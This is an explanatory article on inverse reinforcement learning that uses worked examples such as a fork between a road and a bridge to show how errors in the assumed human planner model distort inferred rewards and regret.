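# Errors in the Model of the Human Planner: Their Effect on Inferred Rewards and on Regret

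## What does an agent assume when it infers a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent can take, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally stated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists and psychologists call a related idea revealed preference.

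Someone who takes the long way home may enjoy the walk, or may wrongly believe that the short way is closed. The action alone doesn't show which, so an agent that infers a reward from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose actions based on what they want. This assumption is the planner model (many papers call it a behavioural model or a human model). Real people are more complicated than any planner model researchers have written down, so the assumption is always partly wrong. A small error in the model might cause only a small error in the inferred reward, or it might make the reward badly wrong, and there are theorems that seem to support each view.

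### A fork, a road and a bridge

IRL papers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting point, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function and a discount factor.

Suppose a walker who wants to get home stands at a fork between a road and a bridge. The road always leads to a lane, which is one step from the house. The bridge is shorter and leads straight home with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 the walker slips into a marsh, which is also one step from the house. The reward is 10 for arriving home, −9 for landing in the marsh and 0 for entering the lane, and the walk ends at the house. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much.

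The return of a trip is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The road gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the bridge, a dry crossing gives 10 and a slip gives −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The bridge therefore gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the return that someone who follows it can expect from there. A walker who takes the road with probability p has a policy worth 8 + p at the fork. The ranking of all policies by expected return is the policy order, and here it simply follows p. Regret is the true value lost when an agent follows the policy that looks best under an inferred reward instead of the policy that really is best. If a faulty inference sends the agent over the bridge every time, its regret is 9 − 8 = 1. (Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst policy gives normalised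 regret, which does not depend on the units of reward.)

An agent that copies the walker instead of inferring a reward also copies the walker's mistakes, and its behaviour stays tied to the world in which the agent learnt it. Suppose the council repairs the bridge so that nobody slips any more, which makes the bridge worth 10 while the road is still worth 9. An agent that has the reward function can recalculate and switch to the bridge, while an agent that has only copied a habit of taking the road will keep taking it. Inferring the reward is also practical because, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people can easily demonstrate tasks such as walking or driving whose reward they would struggle to write down.

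How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitation learning from preference elicitation. In imitation learning, a false reward does no harm as long as it helps the machine reproduce a skill. Errors in the planner model matter most in preference elicitation, because the aim there is to find out what the person wants.

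### The three standard planner models

Most IRL algorithms assume that the person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximiser of causal entropy. All three models build on the value of an action. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q⋆(s', a') ]

Here R is the reward function, s' is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. At the fork, Q⋆ is 9 for the road and 8 for the bridge.

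Under the **optimality** assumption, the person only takes actions with the highest Q⋆. With the rewards above, the walker takes the road every time. The model is simple, but a single observed bridge crossing has probability zero under it and so rules out every reward function that makes the road strictly better.

**Boltzmann rationality.** The person takes every action with some probability, and the probability rises exponentially with the action's value:

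π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ over a' of exp(β Q⋆(s, a'))

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. The walker takes the road on 73% of trips when β = 1 and on 88% when β = 2. As β approaches zero, the two options become equally likely, and as β increases, the walker's choices approach optimality. β is an inverse temperature, though several papers call it the temperature. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so mistakes that lose little value are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare.

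**Maximal causal entropy.** In this model the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping choices random:

E[ Σ over t of γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β and with a "soft" action value in place of Q⋆:

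Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ over a' of exp(Q_soft(s', a') / α) ]

The causal-entropy model replaces the maximum over later actions with a smooth sum over all of them, so a state with many good options has a higher value than a state with one. Suppose the lane has two pavements that are equally good ways home. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the walker still takes the road on 73% of trips. Under the causal-entropy model with α = 1, the lane's value is 10 + log 2, or about 10.7, and the share of road trips rises to 84%.

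Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a rough picture of bounded rationality. In their example, a traveller chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who knows they sometimes miss connections may well prefer the direct train, even where a flawless planner would not. The same feature lets a causal-entropy maximiser favour an action with a lower Q⋆, which a Boltzmann-rational person never does.

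The word "causal" means that the bonus at each step counts only the randomness of the action, given what the person knows at that moment. A bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the world. With α = 1, it would add about 0.5 to the value of the bridge, before discounting, merely because it is uncertain where the crossing will end. Gleave and Toyer warn that this biases the model towards risky actions. Brian Ziebart introduced the causal version, which is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to games among very large populations.

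### From observed actions to a reward

IRL infers rewards by inverting a planner model, which predicts behaviour from rewards. The most common method is maximum likelihood. For each candidate reward function, the planner model gives the probability of each observed action. The agent multiplies these probabilities together and picks the candidate with the largest product.

Suppose the agent watches 100 trips and counts 73 by road and 27 by bridge. It knows every reward except the one for the marsh, and it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The log odds, log(73/27), are 0.99, so the agent infers that the road is worth about 0.99 more than the bridge. If x is the reward of the marsh, the bridge is worth 8 + 0.2 × (x + 9). Solving for x gives −8.97, very close to the true −9. The agent needs the noise in the walker's choices to make this estimate, because a walker who always took the road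 would reveal only that the marsh is bad enough to avoid.

For causal entropy, there is a second way to find the maximum-likelihood reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "arrived home" and "landed in the marsh". The agent looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that produce each feature as often, on average and after discounting, as the person does. Gleave and Toyer show how to find it by alternately computing the causal-entropy policy for the current weights and shifting the weights towards features that the person produces more often than that policy does. If the computed policy lands in the marsh more often than the walker does, the weight on the marsh goes down. When the weights stop changing, they give the inferred reward.

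Bayesian inference keeps a whole distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain one:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π over t of π_R(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_R is the policy that the planner model assigns to R. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, which start out equally likely: the marsh has a reward of −9, or it has a reward of −4, at which the road and the bridge are worth the same. After ten trips, seven by road and three by bridge, the probability of −9 has risen from 50% to only 69%. After all hundred trips, −9 is almost certain. The Bayesian method therefore shows how much uncertainty remains after ten trips, which a point estimate does not. Its drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. When Gleave and Toyer wrote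 in 2022, researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings such as small grids, whereas they had already applied methods based on causal entropy to simulated robot control.

Both methods use the planner model to compute the probability of an action given a reward. If the model is wrong, more data will not correct it, and the Bayesian agent will become confident in whichever rewards best explain the behaviour under that model.

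### The person follows g, the agent assumes f

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a compact notation for this. Let R be the person's true reward function. Let g be the process that turns the person's reward into behaviour, so that the agent observes the policy g(R). Let f be the planner model that the agent assumes. Given enough data, the agent settles on a reward function R' for which its own model reproduces what it saw:

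f(R') = g(R)

If f and g are the same function, the planner model is correctly specified. If they differ, it is misspecified.

The equation describes an ideal case. It assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling error and the problems caused by states the person never visits. It also assumes that some R' satisfies it, which can fail. A Boltzmann model gives every action a positive probability, so no reward function makes it match a walker who never takes the bridge. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as very rare rather than impossible. These idealisations let the equation cover every algorithm based on a given planner model, however the algorithm works internally.

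The functions f and g contain more than a theory of human error. Computing Q⋆ requires transition probabilities and a discount factor, so f includes the agent's beliefs about what the walker believes about the bridge and how impatient the walker is. An agent that uses the correct form of the Boltzmann model but the wrong discount factor still has a misspecified model.

Some misspecification is practically certain. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues (2021) which found that human data differ observably from data synthesised under the standard assumptions. They also cite a large behavioural literature reporting that people discount the future hyperbolically and respond to risk, while most IRL work assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk. The agent also cannot infer the planner g from behaviour alone, because a different planner with a different reward can produce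 the same policy.

### What stays undetermined when the model is right

Even if f and g coincide, the agent can conclude only that f(R') = f(R), not that R' = R. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. Three kinds of change matter most.

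**Potential shaping** moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 in the lane and 0 everywhere else. Entering the lane now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step from the lane to the house earns 10 − 10 = 0. The road is still worth 9 and the bridge still 8, though the new reward function describes someone who likes entering the lane and gets nothing from the last step home. This works for any Φ because the added terms cancel along any trip and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) and proved that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

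**S'-redistribution** relies on such an assumption, that transition probabilities are fixed. It changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. The bridge's immediate reward averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−9) = 6.2. If the reward for a dry crossing falls to 7.75 and the reward for the marsh rises to 0, the average is still 0.8 × 7.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2. The bridge is still worth 8, but the new reward function describes someone who does not mind the marsh.

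**Positive scaling** multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Doubling them makes the road worth 18 and the bridge 16, so the road is still worth more.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, for given transition probabilities and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

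The theorem follows from the form of a policy's expected return, which is the sum, over all possible steps, of each step's reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that step. The changes to the reward that add the same amount to every policy's return are exactly the combinations of shaping and redistribution. Apart from these changes, two rewards can rank all policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

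How much of this freedom remains depends on the planner model. If the human follows a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β, or a causal-entropy policy with known α, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The scale is also recoverable, because doubling the rewards would make the walker more consistent, raising the share of road trips from 73% to 88% at β = 1. Shaping and redistribution don't change the order of policies, so an agent with a correct model of either kind recovers the true ranking, including which policy is best. This favourable case is the baseline for judging misspecification.

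The optimality model leaves far more reward functions possible. A walker who always takes the road is consistent with any marsh reward below −4. If there were also a ferry, the agent could not tell whether the ferry or the bridge came second. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour never guarantees the full policy order, except when there is one state and two actions. It guarantees the set of best policies only if the person uses every action that ties for best. Otherwise the agent cannot exclude a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all routes are equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than its rivals by the widest margin. The behaviour itself gives no evidence for that choice.

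The guarantee for the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models is also limited, and the limit affects the advantage that a reward was supposed to have over a copied policy. The table gives the values of the road and the bridge, in that order, under the four reward functions from the example. It covers the original setting, then the setting with the bridge repaired, and then the original bridge with a discount factor of 0.5.

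| Reward function | Original setting | Bridge repaired | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 and 8 | 9 and 10 | 5 and 7.2 |
| After potential shaping | 9 and 8 | 9 and 10 | 9 and 7.2 |
| After S'-redistribution | 9 and 8 | 9 and 7.75 | 5 and 7.2 |
| After doubling | 18 and 16 | 18 and 20 | 10 and 14.4 |

In the original setting, all four rewards rank the road first. Once the council repairs the bridge, the true reward ranks the bridge first, but the redistributed one still ranks the road first. When the discount factor changes, the shaped reward gives the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three standard planner models, after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, there are pairs of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well but rank policies in arbitrarily close to opposite orders in the new environment. The same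 holds for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect where the person ends up.

These are worst cases over all the rewards that fit the behaviour. An agent with a sensible prior, for instance that the marsh is unpleasant however one gets there, may avoid them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that combining behaviour from several environments also reduces the ambiguity. Here, watching the walker again after the repair would help the agent tell the two rewards apart, because at β = 1 the true reward predicts the bridge on 73% of trips and the redistributed reward predicts it on only 22%.

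## How does a wrong planner model turn into a wrong reward?

An agent that fits a reward to someone's behaviour usually holds its planner model fixed, including the assumed discount factor, noise level and beliefs. If the person acts for a reason that the model leaves out, the agent can reproduce the behaviour only by changing the reward. It then mistakes impatience for a lack of interest in later rewards, and ignorance for a dislike of whatever the person failed to find.

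### A reward ten steps away

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and has a discount factor of 0.90. The agent knows β and the early reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) explains that a small discount factor amounts to a short planning horizon. The agent therefore overestimates how far ahead the person looks.

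The person values the later reward at 2 × 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.70, which is 0.30 less than the early one. The person therefore waits with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.30)), or about 42% of the time.

Under the Boltzmann model, the agent infers from the 42% waiting rate that the person values the later option at about 0.70. The agent also believes that ten steps of waiting reduce a reward's value only by a factor of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If x is the later reward, then 0.904x = 0.70, so the agent infers that x is about 0.77, when it is actually 2.

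Acting on this estimate, the agent takes the early reward every time. At a discount factor of 0.99 the later reward is really worth 1.81, so the agent's regret is 0.81. The person waits 42% of the time, so their average regret is about 0.47, and an agent that copied them would have the same regret. Inferring a reward leads to more regret than imitation here because the agent turns the person's slight tendency to take the early reward into a fixed rule.

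Now suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98. The later reward is worth 1.63 to this person, who waits 65% of the time, and the agent infers a later reward of 1.81. That is still too low, but the agent correctly waits, so its regret is zero.

In general, the agent infers a later reward of 2 × (δ / 0.99)¹⁰ from a person with discount factor δ. When the agent discounts this reward at 0.99, the factors of 0.99¹⁰ cancel and leave 2δ¹⁰, the value the person puts on waiting. The agent therefore waits if 2δ¹⁰ is greater than 1, that is, if δ is greater than about 0.933.

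| Person's discount factor | Share of choices to wait | Inferred later reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 42% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.93 | 49% | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| 0.94 | 52% | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 65% | 1.81 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 69% | 2.00 | 0 |

The inferred reward changes smoothly with the person's discount factor, while regret jumps. As the discount factor rises from 0.93 to 0.94, the inferred reward rises only from 1.07 to 1.19, but that changes the agent's decision, and regret falls from 0.81 to zero. An inferred reward of 1.19 is still far from 2, but the error causes no regret in this choice because the agent only has to rank the two options correctly.

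How much a small error can cost depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the later reward could have any size and arrives after n steps. A person with discount factor δ can then mislead the agent into a loss of at most (0.99 / δ)ⁿ − 1, because a larger later reward would persuade even the impatient person to wait. For a person at 0.98 and a delay of ten steps, this limit is 0.11. For the same person and a delay of a hundred steps, it is 1.76. (Skalse and Abate prove a much more general result, under which even a tiny error in the discount factor can be ruinous.)

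*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the same mechanism on a simulated grid. An agent watches a short-sighted person walk to a nearby reward and wrongly concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

All the regrets above are calculated with a discount factor of 0.99, which treats the person's impatience as a mistake. If it is a preference instead, the right discount factor is 0.90, and the early reward is the better choice because it is worth 1 and the later one is worth 0.70. The agent that inferred 0.77 then has no regret. An agent that knew the true reward of 2 but planned with 0.99 would wait, and would lose 0.30. The person's observed choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the impatience is a mistake or a preference.

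*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) depends on a similar judgement. It models a person as a fast, impatient system and a slower, patient one that can override the first with effort. The paper finds that ordinary IRL, applied to such a person, can infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that reduce the patient system's utility, which the paper assumes is the person's true utility. Someone who thinks the person's desire for a donut is as real as their desire to diet would judge some of those interventions differently.

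### More data of the same kind

As the agent watches more choices by the person with a discount factor of 0.90, its estimate becomes more precise but converges on 0.77 instead of 2. The standard error is about 0.22 after 100 choices and about 0.02 after 10,000.

A standard result in statistics gives the general rule. Let π be the person's real policy and π_R the policy that the planner model predicts for a reward function R. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of R approaches

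E[ log π_R(a | s) ] = E[ log π(a | s) ] − D(π ‖ π_R)

where E is the average over the states the person visits and the actions the person takes there. The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit data from the real policy:

D(π ‖ π_R) = E[ log( π(a | s) / π_R(a | s) ) ]

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree in every state the person visits, and positive otherwise. The term E[ log π(a | s) ] does not depend on R, so the reward with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest KL divergence. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the reward whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour, whether or not the planner model is right.

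Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this for independent observations and cite a 1982 paper by the econometrician Halbert White for the exact conditions. Successive steps of one person's behaviour are not independent, but White's later work covers many kinds of dependent data. In a review of White's monograph, Shalizi notes that some misspecified models do not converge, even to a best approximation.

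KL divergence is not symmetric. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use the direction above because it averages over what the person does. As a result, the divergence is large when the planner model treats a real action as nearly impossible, and infinite when the model rules that action out. Predicting actions that the person never takes increases the divergence much less.

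In the delayed-reward example, the smallest KL divergence is zero. With a later reward of 0.77, the agent's model predicts that the person will wait 42% of the time, exactly as observed, so no test on these choices could reveal the error.

A perfect fit of this kind is sometimes harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an expert who maximises causal entropy is more or less random than the agent assumes, the agent infers a rescaled reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The wrong discount factor is worse because it shrinks the later reward but not the early one.

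New kinds of data can expose the error. Suppose the same impatient person also chooses between 1 now and 2 after one step. The person waits 69% of the time, but an agent that has inferred a value of 0.77 for the later reward predicts 44%. With a discount factor of 0.99, no single value of the later reward explains both 69% at one step and 42% at ten.

If the agent fits both kinds of choice together, it infers a compromise reward that depends on the proportion of each kind in the data, even though the person's wants don't change. With equal numbers of each, the KL-closest reward is about 1.32. The model then predicts waiting on 58% and 55% of occasions, which is wrong for both delays, but the agent correctly waits at both. If nine tenths of the data come from the ten-step choice, the KL-closest reward is about 0.89 and the agent never waits.

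In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt draws the same lesson from fitting a straight line to a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and no line fitted to one part predicts the rest well. This misspecification error differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in a small dataset. Enough data fixes overfitting, but misspecification error can persist however much data there is.

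The usual formula for standard errors also stops working when the model can't match the data. The replacement, which the Stanford notes call the sandwich estimator, measures uncertainty about the KL-closest parameter but not how far that parameter is from the truth.

### Where the planner model goes wrong

The discount factor is only one part of a planner model. Steinhardt and Evans's *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (republished on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018) describes how errors can also come from misjudging the person's available actions, information and biases, and from plans that take longer to complete than the agent's record covers.

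An agent may be wrong about what the person could have done. If it thinks an unavailable action was available, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action. At the fork, for instance, if the bridge were locked and the agent didn't know, a walker who always took the road would seem to dread the marsh.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging. The shopper was effectively unable to judge a cheaper alternative on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both products fairly will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot is so wrong about the options that a person's choice looks like the worst one for their true reward, and the robot moves towards the opposite reward.

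Even identifying the action can be difficult. IRL usually takes a list of states and actions as input, but videos and history books aren't divided into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether we can infer anything about the pilot's values from the blow depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand. An agent that uses a ready-made program to label actions adopts that program's labels and can't check them, because it never observes the mental process.

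An agent can also infer the wrong reward when it misjudges what a person knows. In one example, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the agent assumes the person knew the opening hours, it will look for another motive, such as a liking for walks. In another example, someone takes a drug widely known not to work. That person may wrongly believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

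What people know also changes over time. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. An agent might conclude that this person likes resetting passwords. Recent work includes such limits in the planner model. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models memory decay in a simulated navigation task and recovers its strength from fewer than 100 observed steps. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves guarantees for inferring the reward in some cases and shows that no guarantee is possible in others.

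Biases are hard to model with a noise parameter because they push choices in a consistent direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model of random error can't distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

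Hyperbolic discounting is a well-studied bias of this kind. A hyperbolic discounter might value a reward d days away at 1 / (1 + d) of its size. They would then take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to the $100. With exponential discounting, preferences between two dated rewards never reverse just because time passes.

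*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a planner model that allows for such reversals. In its example, a person who sets out for a vegetarian cafe may pass a donut shop on the way and give in to temptation. Across three outings, the person eats donuts twice and reaches the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats one outing as noise. The model with time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, which slightly favors the cafe even though the person chose donuts more often.

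Steinhardt and Evans show how such an inference develops day by day. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing carries a penalty of 1, finishing has an unknown reward, and each day of delay reduces that reward very slightly. A rational person would therefore write the paper on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

They compare two Bayesian agents watching Alice. One assumes that she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days, it is very confident that finishing isn't worth the work to her. When she finally writes the paper, its estimate returns to roughly where it started, because it now explains all nine days as the behaviour of a very noisy person. The other agent allows that Alice may discount hyperbolically, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

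Because the noise level is free to vary here, the faulty model attributes Alice's procrastination to a low reward for most of the period and to noise at the end. An assistant using this model on day six might have helped her drop a paper she cared about. After day nine, it would have learnt almost nothing about her preference from watching her write the paper.

Long-term plans raise another problem, because the agent may see only a small part of them. Internet companies have short records of many people but few complete records of anyone's life. A website may record someone reading course notes most evenings without recording the exam or the internship that made the reading worthwhile. The reading then looks like something the person does for its own sake.

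Combining records from different people doesn't solve this. Steinhardt and Evans compare the problem to election polls, where a two-point rise in a candidate's support may mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, two people who do different things on the same evening may have different goals, or may be at different stages of the same plan.

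### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days. If a second model includes the goal but has a small error in how the person plans, and that error makes it wrong on two days, it is correct on only 98. An agent that selects models by their predictions will then choose the one with the wrong reward.

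Steinhardt and Evans argue that longer plans make this worse, because the goal accounts for a smaller share of the predictions. A large change in the model of the person may barely change its predictive accuracy, so a minor flaw elsewhere in the better model can outweigh its advantage.

They also raise an objection to their own example. Someone who studies to pass an exam studies differently from someone who studies for pleasure, so a model that accounts for the goal should predict many small details better. They answer with an example from the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as little more than a sequence of words predicted it better than models built around trees. This shows that a theory can describe the underlying structure and still predict less accurately than a model that mostly ignores it. The example is an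 analogy rather than evidence about IRL, and how far it carries over depends on how detailed the behavioural records are.

The model with the wrong reward fails when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, but the model predicts that they will keep doing the boring tasks. Steinhardt therefore suggests judging an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour across many different situations, including hypothetical ones. He admits that it is unclear how to train a system to do this, since nobody can observe what people do in hypothetical situations. The delayed-reward example shows the appeal of this test, since the estimate of 0.77 fits every choice at a ten-step delay but fails as soon as the delay changes.

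Even this test would not always be enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health risks, or he may believe he would relapse whatever he did. A model in which Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans think the model may still be wrong about what he values, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

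People judge cases like Bob's using knowledge of addiction that is hard to write down as a formal assumption. Whether behaviour alone can separate a bias from a preference is a separate question. Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible approach, giving more weight to choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. If those choices reflect a person's values, an agent could learn the values by predicting only those choices. It would still need a way to work out what someone like Bob would choose under those conditions, and they describe finding a safe and practical method as an unsolved problem.

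## How is the damage measured?

In the delayed-reward example, the person's behaviour barely differed between the case with large regret and the case with none. The size of an error therefore depends on whether we measure it in the planner model, in the inferred reward or in what the agent then does.

### Model error, reward error and regret

Model error is the gap between how the person behaves and how the planner model predicts they would behave given their true reward. Hong and colleagues measure it with KL divergence. Model error differs from how well the model fits the data. The agent could perfectly match the choices of the person with a discount factor of 0.90, but only with a wrong reward. At the true reward of 2, its model predicts that the person waits 69% of the time, when they actually wait 42% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15. Calculating this number requires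 knowing the true reward.

Reward error is the gap between the inferred and the true reward. The table sets both errors beside regret for the delayed-reward example.

| Person's discount factor | Model error (KL divergence) | Reward error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 0.93 | 0.086 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 0.94 | 0.065 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 |

A person may choose in many states and could have many possible rewards, so a single figure for model error has to combine many comparisons. Hong and colleagues do this in two ways. With g for the person's real planner and f for the assumed one, as before, they are:

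worst-case error = max over R and s of D( g(R)(s) ‖ f(R)(s) )

weighted error = E over visited s of D( g(R*)(s) ‖ f(R*)(s) )

The worst-case error is the largest divergence across all states and all rewards the person might have had. The weighted error is the average divergence under the true reward R*, with each state weighted by how often the person visits it. For the person with a discount factor of 0.90, the weighted error is 0.15 and the worst-case error is about 0.56. The worst case occurs when the later reward is about 6, because the model then assigns a probability close to 1 to waiting, but the person still often doesn't wait.

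Hong and colleagues use the worst-case error to show that inference can fail, since a failure is more striking if the model was nearly right everywhere. They use the weighted error to bound the reward error, since a guarantee is more useful if it requires the model to be accurate only on average.

### Absolute and normalised regret

Suppose a person chooses lunch every day from soup, pasta and liver, which are worth 3, 2 and 0 to them. An agent infers values of 2, 3 and 0 instead, so it always orders pasta. Its regret is 1 per day. The best and worst policies differ by 3 per day, so its normalised regret is 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total regret is 10 and the total range is 30, which again gives 1/3.

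Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for normalised regret because an absolute loss means little without a scale. If the canteen replaces liver with a salad worth 1.9, the agent still loses 1 per day, but that loss is now 91% of the difference between the best and worst dishes. A weakness of normalised regret is that it depends on the worst option available. If the third dish would make the person seriously ill and is worth −97, ordering pasta gives a normalised regret of only 0.01, although the loss is still 1 per day.

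Regret also depends on the environment. Suppose the agent infers rewards of 3, 0 and 2, which puts soup first but reverses the other two dishes. It orders soup every day and has no regret. When the canteen runs out of soup, the agent orders liver, and its regret is 2, the most it could lose. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a case like this to criticise the usual way of testing a learned reward. This test, which they call the rollout method, trains a policy on the learned reward and scores it with the true reward. The agent would pass if it were tested while soup was available.

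The rollout method can also give a good reward a poor score, because the training algorithm may fail to optimise it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which studies language models trained on learned rewards, proves that training on a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can improve the true reward much more slowly than training on one that orders most pairs wrongly. This happens when the accurate reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers that the untrained system tends to produce. A poor score after a fixed amount of training may therefore come from slow learning instead of a wrong reward.

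### Why ordinary distance misleads

We could instead compare the two reward functions directly, but the ordinary distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries) doesn't reliably reflect how they rank policies. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (300, 200, 0) are 357 apart but rank every policy identically, while (0.003, 0.002, 0) and (−0.003, −0.002, 0) are only 0.007 apart and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate show that the same thing happens with any reward function that doesn't value all policies equally. Multiplying it by a large number gives a function arbitrarily far from the original that ranks policies the same way, and shrinking it gives one arbitrarily close to its own negative, which ranks them in reverse.

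Hong and colleagues measure reward error as the squared distance between the parameters of the inferred and true reward functions. They point out that a small difference between the two can cause a large loss in some new environments where an agent might use the inferred reward. They cannot bound how badly a policy will do in a test environment without knowing something about that environment.

The delayed-reward example shows how this can happen. After watching the person with a discount factor of 0.98, the agent infers 1.81 for the later reward instead of 2 and has no regret. But suppose a different environment offers either 19 early rewards or 10 later ones, all available at once. The second offer is worth 20, but the agent values it at 18.1 and takes the 19 early rewards. It loses 1 each time, or 1,000 over a thousand repetitions, ignoring discounting.

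Parameter distance makes more sense here than in the lunch example because the early reward is fixed at 1, which rules out rescaling. Errors of the same size can still cause different amounts of regret. Inferred rewards of 1.07 and 2.93 are both 0.93 away from 2, but in the original ten-step choice the first leads to a regret of 0.81 and the second to none. Hong and colleagues suggest better measures of reward similarity as future work.

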